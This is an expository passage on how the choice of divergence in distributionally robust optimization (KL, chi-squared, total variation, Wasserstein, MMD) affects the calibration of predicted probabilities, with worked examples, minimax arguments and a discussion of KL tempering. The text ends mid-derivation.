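# How the choice of divergence in distributionally robust optimization affects the calibration of predictors

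## Calibration, robust training and the distances between distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for conditions that may differ from those in its training data. While ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data, DRO minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, usually all those within some distance of the data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

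A doctor who reads "10% risk of heart disease" expects about one in ten such patients to have it. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in this way. Robust training can harm calibration because it fits the model to the worst case in a set of distributions, and the model then tends to report that distribution's probabilities. The size and direction of the error depend largely on the distance used to define the set.

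### Calibrated probabilities

Take a yes-or-no outcome, with label $y=1$ for yes. A model maps each input $x$ to a predicted probability $f(x)$ that the label is 1. It is calibrated on a distribution if, for every value $v$ that it reports,

$$P(y=1 \mid f(x)=v) = v.$$

Of the cases to which it gives 70%, 70% turn out positive.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate the practical value of calibration with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, even if a better forecast exists. They prove that this holds for every decision task, and that only calibrated forecasts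 have this property. With a miscalibrated forecast, the user would have to know the error and correct for it before choosing a threshold.

The running example, called the "reference population", has two equally common kinds of input, A and B. 90% of A cases and 60% of B cases are positive. A model that reports 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B is calibrated. So is a model that reports 0.75 on everything, since 75% of all cases are positive. The second model is much less useful because it gives A and B the same prediction. Calibration does not guarantee refinement, which is how well predictions separate likely from unlikely cases, whatever numbers the model assigns to them.

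### Measuring miscalibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) credits to Foster and Vohra (1997):

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,P(y=1\mid f(x)) - f(x)\,\bigr|.$$

Calibration error is the average gap between each probability the model outputs and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the model outputs that probability. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 on A and 0.70 on B.

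| Kind | Prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of cases | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| ECE | | | | | 0.075 |

The absolute value stops errors from cancelling. A model that predicts 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B has the right average prediction, 0.75, but an ECE of 0.1.

ECE is flawed because it is discontinuous. The model that reports 0.75 everywhere has an ECE of zero. If it instead reports 0.7501 on A and 0.7499 on B, a change no user would notice, the two kinds form separate groups, each about 0.15 away from its observed frequency, and the ECE jumps to about 0.15. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case, in which one input is always negative and the other always positive. Reporting 1/2 on both gives an ECE of 0, and moving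 the two reports slightly apart raises it to almost 1/2.

In practice, people sort predictions into bins and compare averages within each bin, which hides the problem without removing it. In the example of Błasiok and colleagues, an odd number of equal bins puts both predictions in the middle bin and gives a calibration error of 0, while an even number separates them at 1/2 and gives an error of nearly 1/2. They also cite two empirical studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. The problem is common in practice because a neural network is likely to give a slightly different output for every input.

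Their remedy starts from a ground truth, the distance to calibration. It is the smallest average change in predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

For the nudged model it is at most 0.0001, as one would hope. Computing it exactly requires knowledge of the inputs as well as the predictions and labels, so researchers approximate it. The leading approximation is the smooth calibration error,

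$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(f(x))\,(y-f(x))\bigr],$$

where $w$ takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than its argument. Without that speed limit the formula gives ECE again, since $w$ could then jump from −1 to 1 between 0.7499 and 0.7501 and pick up both gaps at full strength. With the limit, the nudged model's smooth error is about 0.000015. Błasiok and colleagues proved bounds in both directions, which *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) restates as $\mathrm{smCE}\le \mathrm{dCE}\le 4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$. They found two more measures with comparable guarantees: one averages over randomly placed bins, and the other compares predictions through a Laplace kernel. For people who insist on ordinary bins, they recommend shifting the boundaries at random and adding the average bin width to the result.

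Predictions with a small smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues return to the two inputs with certain labels and consider a model that reports just over 1/2 on the negative one and just under 1/2 on the positive one. Its smooth error is tiny, but anyone who acts on whether the prediction exceeds 1/2 gets every case wrong. They fix this by adding a little random noise to predictions before deciding. Gopalan and Hu define the calibration decision loss as the most that a user can lose by trusting the forecast, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and show that it lies between $\mathrm{ECE}^2$ and $2\,\mathrm{ECE}$. So although ECE can greatly overstate how far a model is from calibration, a small ECE guarantees that users lose little by trusting the forecast, even without added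 noise. On the reference population, where a model makes at most two distinct predictions, ECE is easy to interpret as long as those predictions are well apart.

### Proper losses, and what ordinary training returns

Whether training produces calibrated predictions depends first on the loss it minimises. A loss is proper if, when the label is 1 with probability $q$, reporting $q$ gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give the two common examples, log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, and the Brier score is a squared error. Absolute error is not proper. On A its expected value is $0.9(1-p)+0.1p$, which keeps falling until $p=1$, so a model that minimised it would predict label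 1 with certainty.

For log loss the check takes two lines. If the true probability is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p)=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $p=q$. The minimum expected loss, $-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$, is the Shannon entropy. For a general proper loss, the lowest achievable expected loss is the generalized entropy. For log loss, the extra expected loss from reporting $p$ instead of $q$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probabilities.

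An unrestricted model can choose its prediction at each input independently of the others. The expected loss over the population is an average of terms like $L(p)$, one for each input, and the model can minimise each term separately. The minimiser is $f(x)=P(y=1\mid x)$, the true conditional probability at every input. This predictor is calibrated because averaging the true probabilities over all inputs that share the prediction $v$ gives $v$.

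Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average loss on the sample. With enough data and an unrestricted model, ERM on the reference population predicts 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B. These predictions are the baseline for judging every robust alternative.

Both conditions matter. A model whose outputs could not exceed 0.8 would output 0.8 for A and be miscalibrated there, even without an adversary. Finite data also cause problems. Berta and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, as it trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection. Calibration and refinement peaked at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss optimized neither. Real ERM networks are therefore an imperfect baseline, which makes it harder to tell how much miscalibration robust training has added.

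Any proper loss splits into the two quantities that Berta and colleagues tracked. Write $C=P(y=1\mid f(x))$ for the observed frequency among cases that share a prediction, $e(C)$ for the generalized entropy, and $d(f(x),C)$ for the extra loss from reporting $f(x)$ when the frequency is $C$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(x),C)]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

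Among the cases with prediction $v$, labels are positive at rate $C$, so their average loss is the expected loss from predicting $v$ when the true probability is $C$. This loss is the unavoidable part $e(C)$ plus the excess $d(v,C)$, and averaging over $v$ gives the formula. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) attributes the result to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), older work uses "reliability" for calibration and "sharpness" or "resolution" for refinement.

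Here is the split for five models on the reference population, with log loss in natural logarithms.

| Prediction on A | Prediction on B | ECE | Log loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.521 | 0.022 | 0.499 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.520 | 0.021 | 0.499 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.768 | 0.269 | 0.499 |

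The last model has its two numbers the wrong way round, but its refinement error equals that of the perfect model because it still separates A from B. Relabelling its outputs, by swapping the two numbers, would recover the perfect model. Berta and colleagues define calibration error as the loss that the best possible relabelling would remove, and refinement error as the loss that would remain. The model that predicts 0.75 for everything has no calibration error, so no relabelling can improve it. If a robust method distorts 0.9 and 0.6 but keeps them distinct, relabelling can in principle undo the damage. Merging the two numbers is worse, because the outputs no longer distinguish A from B.

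### The robust problem

Let $P$ be the training distribution over pairs of input and label. DRO solves

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],\qquad \mathcal U=\{Q: D(Q,P)\le r\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set (called the "ambiguity set" in most of the literature), $D$ is a distance between distributions and $r$ is the radius. Some uncertainty sets have no radius, such as the set of all mixtures of a few known groups. If $D$ is zero only for identical distributions, the problem at radius zero is ERM. At the other extreme, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a set containing every possible distribution reduces the problem to protecting against the single worst outcome.

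We can think of the inner maximisation as an adversary who sees the model and then picks the distribution. Against the ERM model, the adversary faces four kinds of example.

| Example | Share of data | Log loss under ERM |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 45% | 0.105 |
| A, negative | 5% | 2.303 |
| B, positive | 30% | 0.511 |
| B, negative | 20% | 0.916 |

The rare negatives among A have by far the highest loss, so adding more of them would raise the average loss most. A model trained against this shift will lower its prediction on A. The size of the reduction depends on whether the adversary can produce such examples, and on how far doing so moves the distribution from the original.

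The word "calibration" has two other related uses that are easily confused with this one. A classification-calibrated loss is one whose minimiser gives the right yes-or-no decision. The hinge loss of support vector machines is an example. Its best score is +1 for any input that is more likely positive than negative, so A and B both receive +1. Both decisions are right, but the scores no longer distinguish 0.9 from 0.6. Writers on DRO also speak of calibrating the uncertainty set, which means choosing its radius or other parameters. Rahimian and Mehrotra use the word this way, as does *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), where Wasserstein sets "if properly calibrated" serve as confidence sets for the unknown distribution. Calibrating the radius in this sense does not make the resulting probabilities calibrated. From here on, "calibration"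 without qualification means agreement between probabilities and frequencies.

### Four distances

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats three families of sets as standard: f-divergence balls, Wasserstein balls, and sets that constrain moments such as the mean and covariance. The three families let the adversary change the distribution in quite different ways.

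An f-divergence compares the two distributions through the ratio of their densities:

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],\qquad \phi\ \text{convex},\ \phi(1)=0.$$

The ratio is the factor by which the adversary multiplies an example's weight. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$, and chi-squared divergence uses $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$. When an example's weight doubles, $\phi$ is 0.39 for KL and 1 for chi-squared. When the weight is multiplied by ten, the values are 14 and 81, so chi-squared penalizes extreme weights relatively more. Under both, the adversary can only reweight existing examples. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a shortcoming, because no distribution in a KL ball has mass where the training distribution has none. The adversary reweights pairs of input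 and label, so it can lower the positive rate of A by giving more weight to the negatives in A, which is why these divergence balls disturb calibration.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)=\sup_{S}\,|Q(S)-P(S)|.$$

Total variation is also an f-divergence, with $\phi(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$, but this function grows slowly enough that the divergence stays finite when the adversary adds new examples. The adversary can replace 5% of the data with anything, and the total variation distance from the original data will be at most 0.05. Kuhn and colleagues observe that most of the literature excludes new examples by definition and allows only reweighting of existing ones.

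Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving the mass of one distribution until it becomes the other. With $d$ as the distance between two examples, and the infimum running over all plans $\gamma$ that carry $P$ to $Q$,

$$W_1(Q,P)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\bigl[d(z,z')\bigr].$$

Here the adversary moves examples. It can shift an input slightly to a point where no training example lay, or flip a label, and the penalty grows with the distance moved. The data do not determine how heavily to penalize flipping a label relative to moving an input, so someone has to choose.

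These last two distances correspond to two calibration measures already discussed, ECE and smooth calibration error. Both measures can be understood by comparing the real pairs of prediction and label with simulated pairs, in which each label is 1 with the predicted probability. If the model is calibrated, the two distributions are identical. Gopalan and Hu show that ECE is exactly the total variation distance between them, and that smooth calibration error equals their Wasserstein distance up to a factor of two. This explains the jump in ECE, because total variation distance, unlike Wasserstein distance, does not take into account how close two different values such as 0.7499 and 0.7501 are.

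Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity between examples, generates a space $\mathcal H$ of functions, and MMD is the largest difference in average over functions of norm at most 1 in that space:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(Q,P)=\sup_{\|h\|_{\mathcal H}\le 1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h]\bigr).$$

The adversary may rearrange the data in any way that changes these averages only a little. Moment sets are a cruder version that constrain only a short list of averages. Kuhn and colleagues warn that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such sets always include some implausible distributions.

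Measuring the same shift in each way shows how the measures differ. Suppose the negatives in A double from 5% to 10% of all data, and the positives in A fall by five percentage points. The true rate on A then falls from 0.9 to 0.8, while B does not change.

| Distance | Size of this shift | The adversary's power |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.022 | reweight existing examples |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.056 | reweight existing examples |
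| Total variation | 0.050 | reweight, or replace a share of the data |
| Wasserstein, a label flip costing 1 | 0.050 | move inputs, flip labels |
| MMD, with a kernel that is 1 for identical examples and 0 otherwise | 0.071 | alter averages |

If the transport cost of flipping a label is 10, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5, and if flips are impossible, no Wasserstein ball includes the shift, whatever its radius. Equal radii are also barely comparable across distances. At a radius of 0.05, this shift lies well inside the KL ball but outside the chi-squared ball.

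## Why a robust predictor is calibrated for the worst-case distribution

The distances differ in what they let the adversary do, but they all lead to the same kind of predictor if the loss is proper, the uncertainty set is convex and compact, and the model can report any probability at any input. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a compact set is, roughly, bounded and includes its own boundary. Under these conditions, the robust predictor reports the conditional probabilities of the distribution in the set with the greatest generalized entropy. This is the distribution whose labels are hardest to predict, even for someone who knows it exactly. The choice of distance determines which distribution that is.

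### The minimax argument

Write $H(Q)$ for the generalized entropy of a distribution $Q$:

$$H(Q)=\min_f \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

In DRO the learner moves first and the adversary responds. Suppose they moved in the other order, so that the adversary committed to a distribution and the learner fitted a model to it. Moving second can only help the learner, so

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\min_f \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)]\ \le\ \min_f\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

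Under the conditions above, the two sides are equal. The expected loss is linear in $Q$ because it is an average over $Q$, and it is convex in the prediction for log loss and the Brier score. Von Neumann's minimax theorem and Sion's later extension give equality for games with these properties.

On the left side, the adversary chooses $Q$ first, so the learner trains on $Q$ as usual. The best prediction is then $Q(y=1\mid x)$, and the resulting loss is $H(Q)$. The adversary therefore picks the member $Q^*$ with the greatest entropy, and both sides equal $H(Q^*)$.

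Now take a robust predictor $f^*$. Its highest expected loss over the set is $H(Q^*)$, so its loss on $Q^*$ itself is at most $H(Q^*)$. No model can do better than that on $Q^*$, and under a strictly proper loss only the true conditional probabilities do as well. Hence

$$f^*(x)=Q^*(y=1\mid x).$$

A model that outputs a distribution's true conditional probabilities is calibrated on that distribution, so $f^*$ is calibrated on $Q^*$. The distribution $Q^*$ is also a worst-case distribution for $f^*$, because $f^*$ has loss $H(Q^*)$ on it and no higher loss on any other distribution in the set.

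Suppose the adversary can change the positive rate of each kind in the reference population by up to 0.1, while A and B stay equally common. The rate on A can then lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and the rate on B from 0.5 to 0.7. A binary label has the most entropy when its positive rate is 1/2, so $Q^*$ has rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and the robust model predicts those rates. Its worst-case log loss is 0.597, compared with 0.629 for the ERM model, which predicts 0.9 and 0.6. On the training distribution, ERM does better, with a loss of 0.499 and an ECE of zero, while the robust model has a loss of 0.527 and an ECE of 0.1.

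Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace the result for log loss to Topsøe (1979) and extend it to other losses, subject to regularity conditions. Their simplest proof concerns sets of distributions that fix an average. For example, suppose an outcome $k$ can be 0, 1 or 2, and all we know is that its mean is 4/7. The distribution with that mean and the greatest Shannon entropy has an exponential form, in this case (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), where each probability is half the one before. Someone who reports this distribution incurs a log loss of $\log(7/4)+k\log 2$ when the outcome is $k$. This loss is linear in $k$, so its expected value depends only on the mean and is 0.956 for every distribution in the set. Any other report has a higher expected loss under (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), and therefore a higher worst-case expected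 loss.

A forecast can have the same expected loss under every distribution in the set and still be miscalibrated under some of them. If the true distribution is (5/7, 0, 2/7), the mean is still 4/7 and the expected loss is still 0.956, but the forecast gives a 2/7 chance to the second outcome, which never occurs. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they caution that minimax methods have problems too.

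### Smoothing probabilities without inputs

The theorem is easiest to see when there are no inputs and a forecaster only assigns probabilities to a list of categories. Raw frequencies give probability zero to any category missing from the sample, which makes the log loss infinite if that category later occurs. The classical remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds a small constant to every count. Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues (2025) instead used DRO in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets*, with a set of all distributions within a given $q$-norm distance of the observed frequencies. They proved that the resulting estimate never gives a category zero probability and gives equally frequent categories the same probability. For $q$ strictly between 1 and infinity, it also preserves the order of the observed frequencies, except where it becomes uniform.

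Kurihara, Yamakawa and Izunaga (2026), in *A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing*, then showed that such a robust estimate is the maximum-entropy distribution in its set, provided the set is compact and convex and contains at least one distribution with no zero probabilities. The uniform distribution has more entropy than any other, so the robust estimate is uniform exactly when the set contains the uniform distribution. The smallest radius at which this happens is the distance from the observed frequencies to the uniform distribution, measured by whatever distance defines the set.

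Their example has four categories with frequencies 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. These differ from 0.25 by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so the 2-norm threshold is $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.224$. For the transport distance, they arrange the categories in a line and place neighboring categories 1/3 apart. To reach the uniform distribution, 0.15 of the mass must move between the first and second categories, 0.20 between the second and third, and 0.15 between the third and fourth. These amounts sum to 0.50, and multiplying by 1/3 gives a threshold of 0.167.

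Below the threshold, the two sets give different estimates. As the 2-norm radius grows, all four probabilities move almost straight towards 0.25. As the transport radius grows, the second category's probability starts at 0.20 and falls slightly, away from 0.25, before it rises. It falls because the adversary gains the most entropy per unit of transport distance by first moving mass from the second category to the first. Moving a little mass from a category with probability $a$ to one with probability $b$ raises the entropy by $\log(a/b)$ per unit moved. From the second category to the first, each unit moved raises the entropy by $\log 2\approx 0.69$ and adds 1/3 to the transport distance, a gain of about 2.1 per unit of distance. From the fourth to the first, each unit raises the entropy by $\log 4\approx 1.39$ but adds 1 to the distance, a gain of only 1.39 per unit of distance.

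A similar threshold exists when there are inputs. The adversary can make positive and negative labels equally likely in both A and B by flipping 20% of all cases from positive to negative within A and 5% within B. This is a total variation distance of 0.25, the smallest that suffices. At that radius and above, the robust model predicts 1/2 for every case, and no relabelling can separate A from B again.

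Moving towards higher entropy can also improve a predictor's probabilities, because frequencies in a small sample tend to be more extreme than the true probabilities. Kurihara and colleagues drew samples of 50 from distributions over 100 categories and measured the KL divergence from the true distribution to each estimate. When the true distribution had three equal smooth peaks, the divergence averaged 0.095 for the transport set, 0.206 for the 2-norm set and 0.203 for Laplace smoothing. When neighbouring categories had unrelated probabilities that were broadly spread, the transport set was the worst of the three, at 0.397 against 0.310 for the 2-norm set and 0.306 for Laplace smoothing. These figures overstate how well all three methods perform, because the methods were tuned on 10,000 further observations from the true distribution, far more than someone with a sample of 50 would have.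 The comparison between the sets still seems informative, and a set whose geometry matches the problem can produce better probabilities than the raw data do.

### Calibration on the other distributions in the set

The training distribution is at the centre of the uncertainty set, while $Q^*$ usually lies on the boundary. The theorem therefore guarantees calibration on a distribution that nobody has sampled, and the model will mostly be used on other distributions. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, bound the calibration error on these other distributions. They study the general problem of training one predictor for a set of distributions, and DRO is a special case.

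The bound takes two steps. On any member $Q$, the loss of $f^*$ is at most $H(Q^*)$, as shown above. That loss also splits into calibration error and refinement error, and refinement error cannot be lower than $H(Q)$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{calibration error of } f^* \text{ on } Q\ \le\ H(Q^*)-H(Q).$$

The figures below are for the set in which each rate can move by 0.1 and the robust model that reports 0.8 and 0.5.

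| Distribution | Rate on A | Rate on B | Entropy | Loss of robust model | Calibration error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.499 | 0.527 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| Most predictable member | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.305 | 0.458 | 0.153 | 0.291 |

The loss falls from row to row while the calibration error rises. The robust guarantee on the loss holds for every distribution in the set, and the loss is lower than guaranteed on the populations where the model's probabilities are most miscalibrated. The bound is loose, at more than three times the actual error on the training data.

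Verma and colleagues conclude that the errors vanish as $Q$ approaches $Q^*$ and can be larger for more predictable distributions. A report of 0.8 therefore means an 80% probability under the worst-case distribution but 90% in the training data. If several hospitals train one risk model together in this way, the same score can mean a different risk at each.

The predictor $f^*$ is also calibrated on some other distributions in the set. These include distributions with the same conditional probabilities as $Q^*$ but a different mix of inputs, and distributions where the errors cancel among inputs that share a prediction. Verma and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 50% for everyone, which is calibrated on any population where half the people are positive.

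They also describe a trade-off between calibration and refinement that remains even at the optimum. In the table above, the model has lost no refinement, so relabelling could remove all of its excess loss. But each population needs its own relabelling, so someone has to identify the population, collect labelled cases from it and correct the model for it.

#### Which decisions the guarantee covers

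An ordinarily calibrated forecast supports every decision task, as in the umbrella example, but the robust guarantee is narrower. Verma and colleagues show that acting on $f^*$ is optimal in the worst case if the decision's costs are consistent with the training loss, which in their proof means that $Q^*$ also maximises the generalized entropy computed from those costs.

This fails in the following example. Suppose a patient's risk of a disease may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so that the robust forecast under log loss is 0.5. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 0.9, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1. A doctor who trusts the forecast expects a loss of 0.45 from treating and 0.5 from not treating, and so treats the patient. If the true risk is 0, the loss is 0.9, whereas never treating has an expected loss of at most 0.5 for any risk in the range. The worst-case risk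 is 0.5 under log loss but 9/19, or about 0.47, under the treatment losses.

Even a forecast of 9/19 would not determine which action to take, because the two actions have the same expected loss there. The only way to keep the worst-case loss down to 0.47 is to randomise, treating with a probability of about 53%. Grünwald and Dawid's general theory allows such randomised actions.

#### Calibration as a correct estimate of the worst-case loss

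Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, consider forecasts that are sets of probabilities, such as "between 20% and 30%". They call a forecast calibrated if it lets the decision-maker estimate losses accurately, as an insurer needs to. For a set of probabilities, that means estimating the worst-case loss.

By this standard, the robust predictor does well on its own training loss, because $H(Q^*)$ is both the loss that $f^*$ implies on $Q^*$ and the highest loss in the set. It can fail for other losses. In the treatment example, the expected loss from treating is 0.45 if we use the single number 0.5, but it could be as high as 0.9 if we use the interval from 0 to 0.5. A predictor can also meet this standard and still get the frequencies in the actual population wrong. For example, a model that predicts 0.8 on A, where 90% are positive,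 may still estimate its worst-case loss correctly.

Fröhlich and Williamson argue that proper scoring and calibration serve separate goals, which align for single probabilities but may not align for sets of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, object that this analysis covers only people who base their decisions on the worst case in the set. Others might average over the set. Singh and colleagues propose that decision-makers tell the forecaster something about how they will use the set.

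#### Choosing the distance to limit the error

Verma and colleagues suggest choosing a distance under which nearby distributions have similar entropies. If the entropies of two distributions never differ by more than $\kappa$ times the distance between them, then in a ball of radius $r$, $H(Q^*)$ exceeds the entropy of the training distribution by at most $\kappa r$, and so the calibration error on the training distribution is at most $\kappa r$. Total variation meets this condition for any bounded loss, since changing a share $\delta$ of the data changes every model's expected loss by at most $\delta$ times the range of the loss.

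They also state, without proof, that KL divergence meets the condition for log loss. This looks wrong at small radii. Lowering a positive rate from 0.9 to 0.89 raises the entropy by 0.021 at a KL divergence of only 0.00054, a ratio of about 40. Lowering it to 0.899 gives a ratio of about 400, and the ratio keeps growing as the change shrinks, so no constant $\kappa$ works. The entropy gap shrinks with the square root of the KL radius. Most of this gap is slack in the bound, though, because predicting 0.89 when the true rate is 0.9 adds only about 0.0005 to the log loss. In practice, their condition seems to support using a small radius more than it supports any particular distance.

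### The same decisions with different probabilities

Robust training with an f-divergence set may not change a predictor's yes-or-no answers at all. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved this in three settings in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* and considered it a defect, because robust training was meant to produce a different classifier.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The adversary gains nothing by favouring one error over another, and can only scale up the weight of all errors together. How much it can do so depends on the original error rate. With a chi-squared radius of 0.04, an error rate of 25% can rise to 34%, and one of 35% to 45%. The classifier that makes fewer errors on the training distribution also makes fewer in the worst case. Minimising worst-case error therefore picks the same classifier as minimising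 ordinary error, unless the adversary is strong enough to push the error to 100%.

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as log loss. Hu and colleagues consider classification-calibrated losses that treat the classes symmetrically, an unrestricted model, full knowledge of the training distribution and an f-divergence with a differentiable $\phi$. Under these conditions, the robust predictor still chooses the label that is more likely under the training distribution, at least on inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives some mass. For log loss, this is because the adversary maximizes entropy. It can move a rate of 0.9 down towards 1/2, but moving it past 1/2 would lower the entropy again. Once the uncertainty set is large enough to contain a distribution with coin-flip labels, the prediction is exactly 1/2 and favours neither label.

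Their remaining theorem covers finite data and almost any model with a single real-valued output, including neural networks. At a stationary point of robust training, where the gradient is zero, the adversary has given each example $i$ a weight $r_i$. Examples with higher losses get at least as much weight, so we can write $r_i=h(\ell_i)$ for some non-decreasing function $h$. The condition for a stationary point becomes

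$$\sum_i r_i\nabla \ell_i=\sum_i h(\ell_i)\,\nabla \ell_i=0.$$

$h(\ell)\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of another loss, whose slope is $h(\ell)$ times the slope of the original. Hu and colleagues call such a loss steeper. The robustly trained model is therefore also a stationary point of ERM on this steeper loss. We cannot write this loss down in advance, because $h$ depends on the data, the radius and the solution itself.

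A steeper version of a proper loss need not be proper, so minimizing it can give miscalibrated probabilities. Hu and colleagues mention that the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss, which is log loss written in terms of log-odds; here $h(\ell)=e^{\ell}$. ERM on the exponential loss gives scores equal to half the true log-odds. Someone who reads those scores as log-odds would get 0.75 for A instead of 0.9, and 0.55 for B instead of 0.6. Both are still above 1/2, so decisions at that threshold don't change, but a user who acts only above 0.8 would now leave A out. Halving the log-odds is an instance of tempering, which is also the effect of KL balls.

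Their experiments used linear models on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. The robust classifier had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight, from 15.4% versus 15.3% on census data to 30.8% versus 25.2% on satellite images. They suspect that the steeper loss made training too sensitive to outliers. Error rates measure only the classifier's decisions, so these results don't show how far its predicted probabilities moved.

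### Where the argument weakens

Linear models like those cannot output an arbitrary probability at every input. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as it is for logistic regression, min-max and max-min may still give the same solution. The robust model is then the best available fit to $Q^*$, and it is as miscalibrated there as ERM would be. If a logistic regression has an intercept, its mean prediction on $Q^*$ still equals the positive rate on $Q^*$. For neural networks, the loss is not convex in the weights, so min-max and max-min can differ. The steeper-loss theorem still applies to them, but if a network fits all its training data, the adversary has almost no loss to reweight.

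Convexity of the set matters too. Suppose there is one kind of input and the set contains two distributions, with positive rates of 0.9 and 0.2. The larger of their two entropies is 0.500. The best robust prediction under log loss is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693 on both, so min-max exceeds max-min. This prediction is calibrated for a mixture with 3/7 of the first distribution and 4/7 of the second, but for neither distribution alone. Adding all mixtures to any set leaves the robust problem unchanged, because the expected loss on a mixture is an average of the expected losses on its parts. The theorem then applies to the enlarged set, and as Verma and colleagues point out, its maximum-entropy member may be a mixture that matches none of the original distributions. Balls defined by f-divergences or Wasserstein distance are already convex, so this problem arises mainly when the set is a short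 list of known groups.

The argument also determines $f^*$ only at inputs where $Q^*$ has positive mass. Suppose the adversary can choose any mix of A and B but cannot change their rates of 0.9 and 0.6. B has the higher entropy, 0.673 against 0.325, so the worst case consists entirely of B, and the robust model must predict 0.6 there. On A, any prediction from 0.52 to 0.998 keeps the expected loss at or below 0.673. All of these models are optimal for the robust problem, but only the one that predicts 0.9 on A matches its true rate.

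## Kullback-Leibler balls: every prediction is tempered by the same factor

When the uncertainty set is a KL ball and the loss is log loss, the log-odds predicted by an unrestricted robust model are the true log-odds divided by the same number, the temperature, at every input. This moves all the predictions towards 1/2 and keeps their order the same. It results from the way the adversary weights the examples.

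### The adversary's weights

Fix a model and a radius $\rho$. The adversary looks for the distribution $Q$ with the highest expected loss among those with $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le\rho$. A classical inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues derive from the convexity of $\phi$, bounds what any $Q$ can achieve. For every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell/\lambda]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{\ell/\lambda}\bigr].$$

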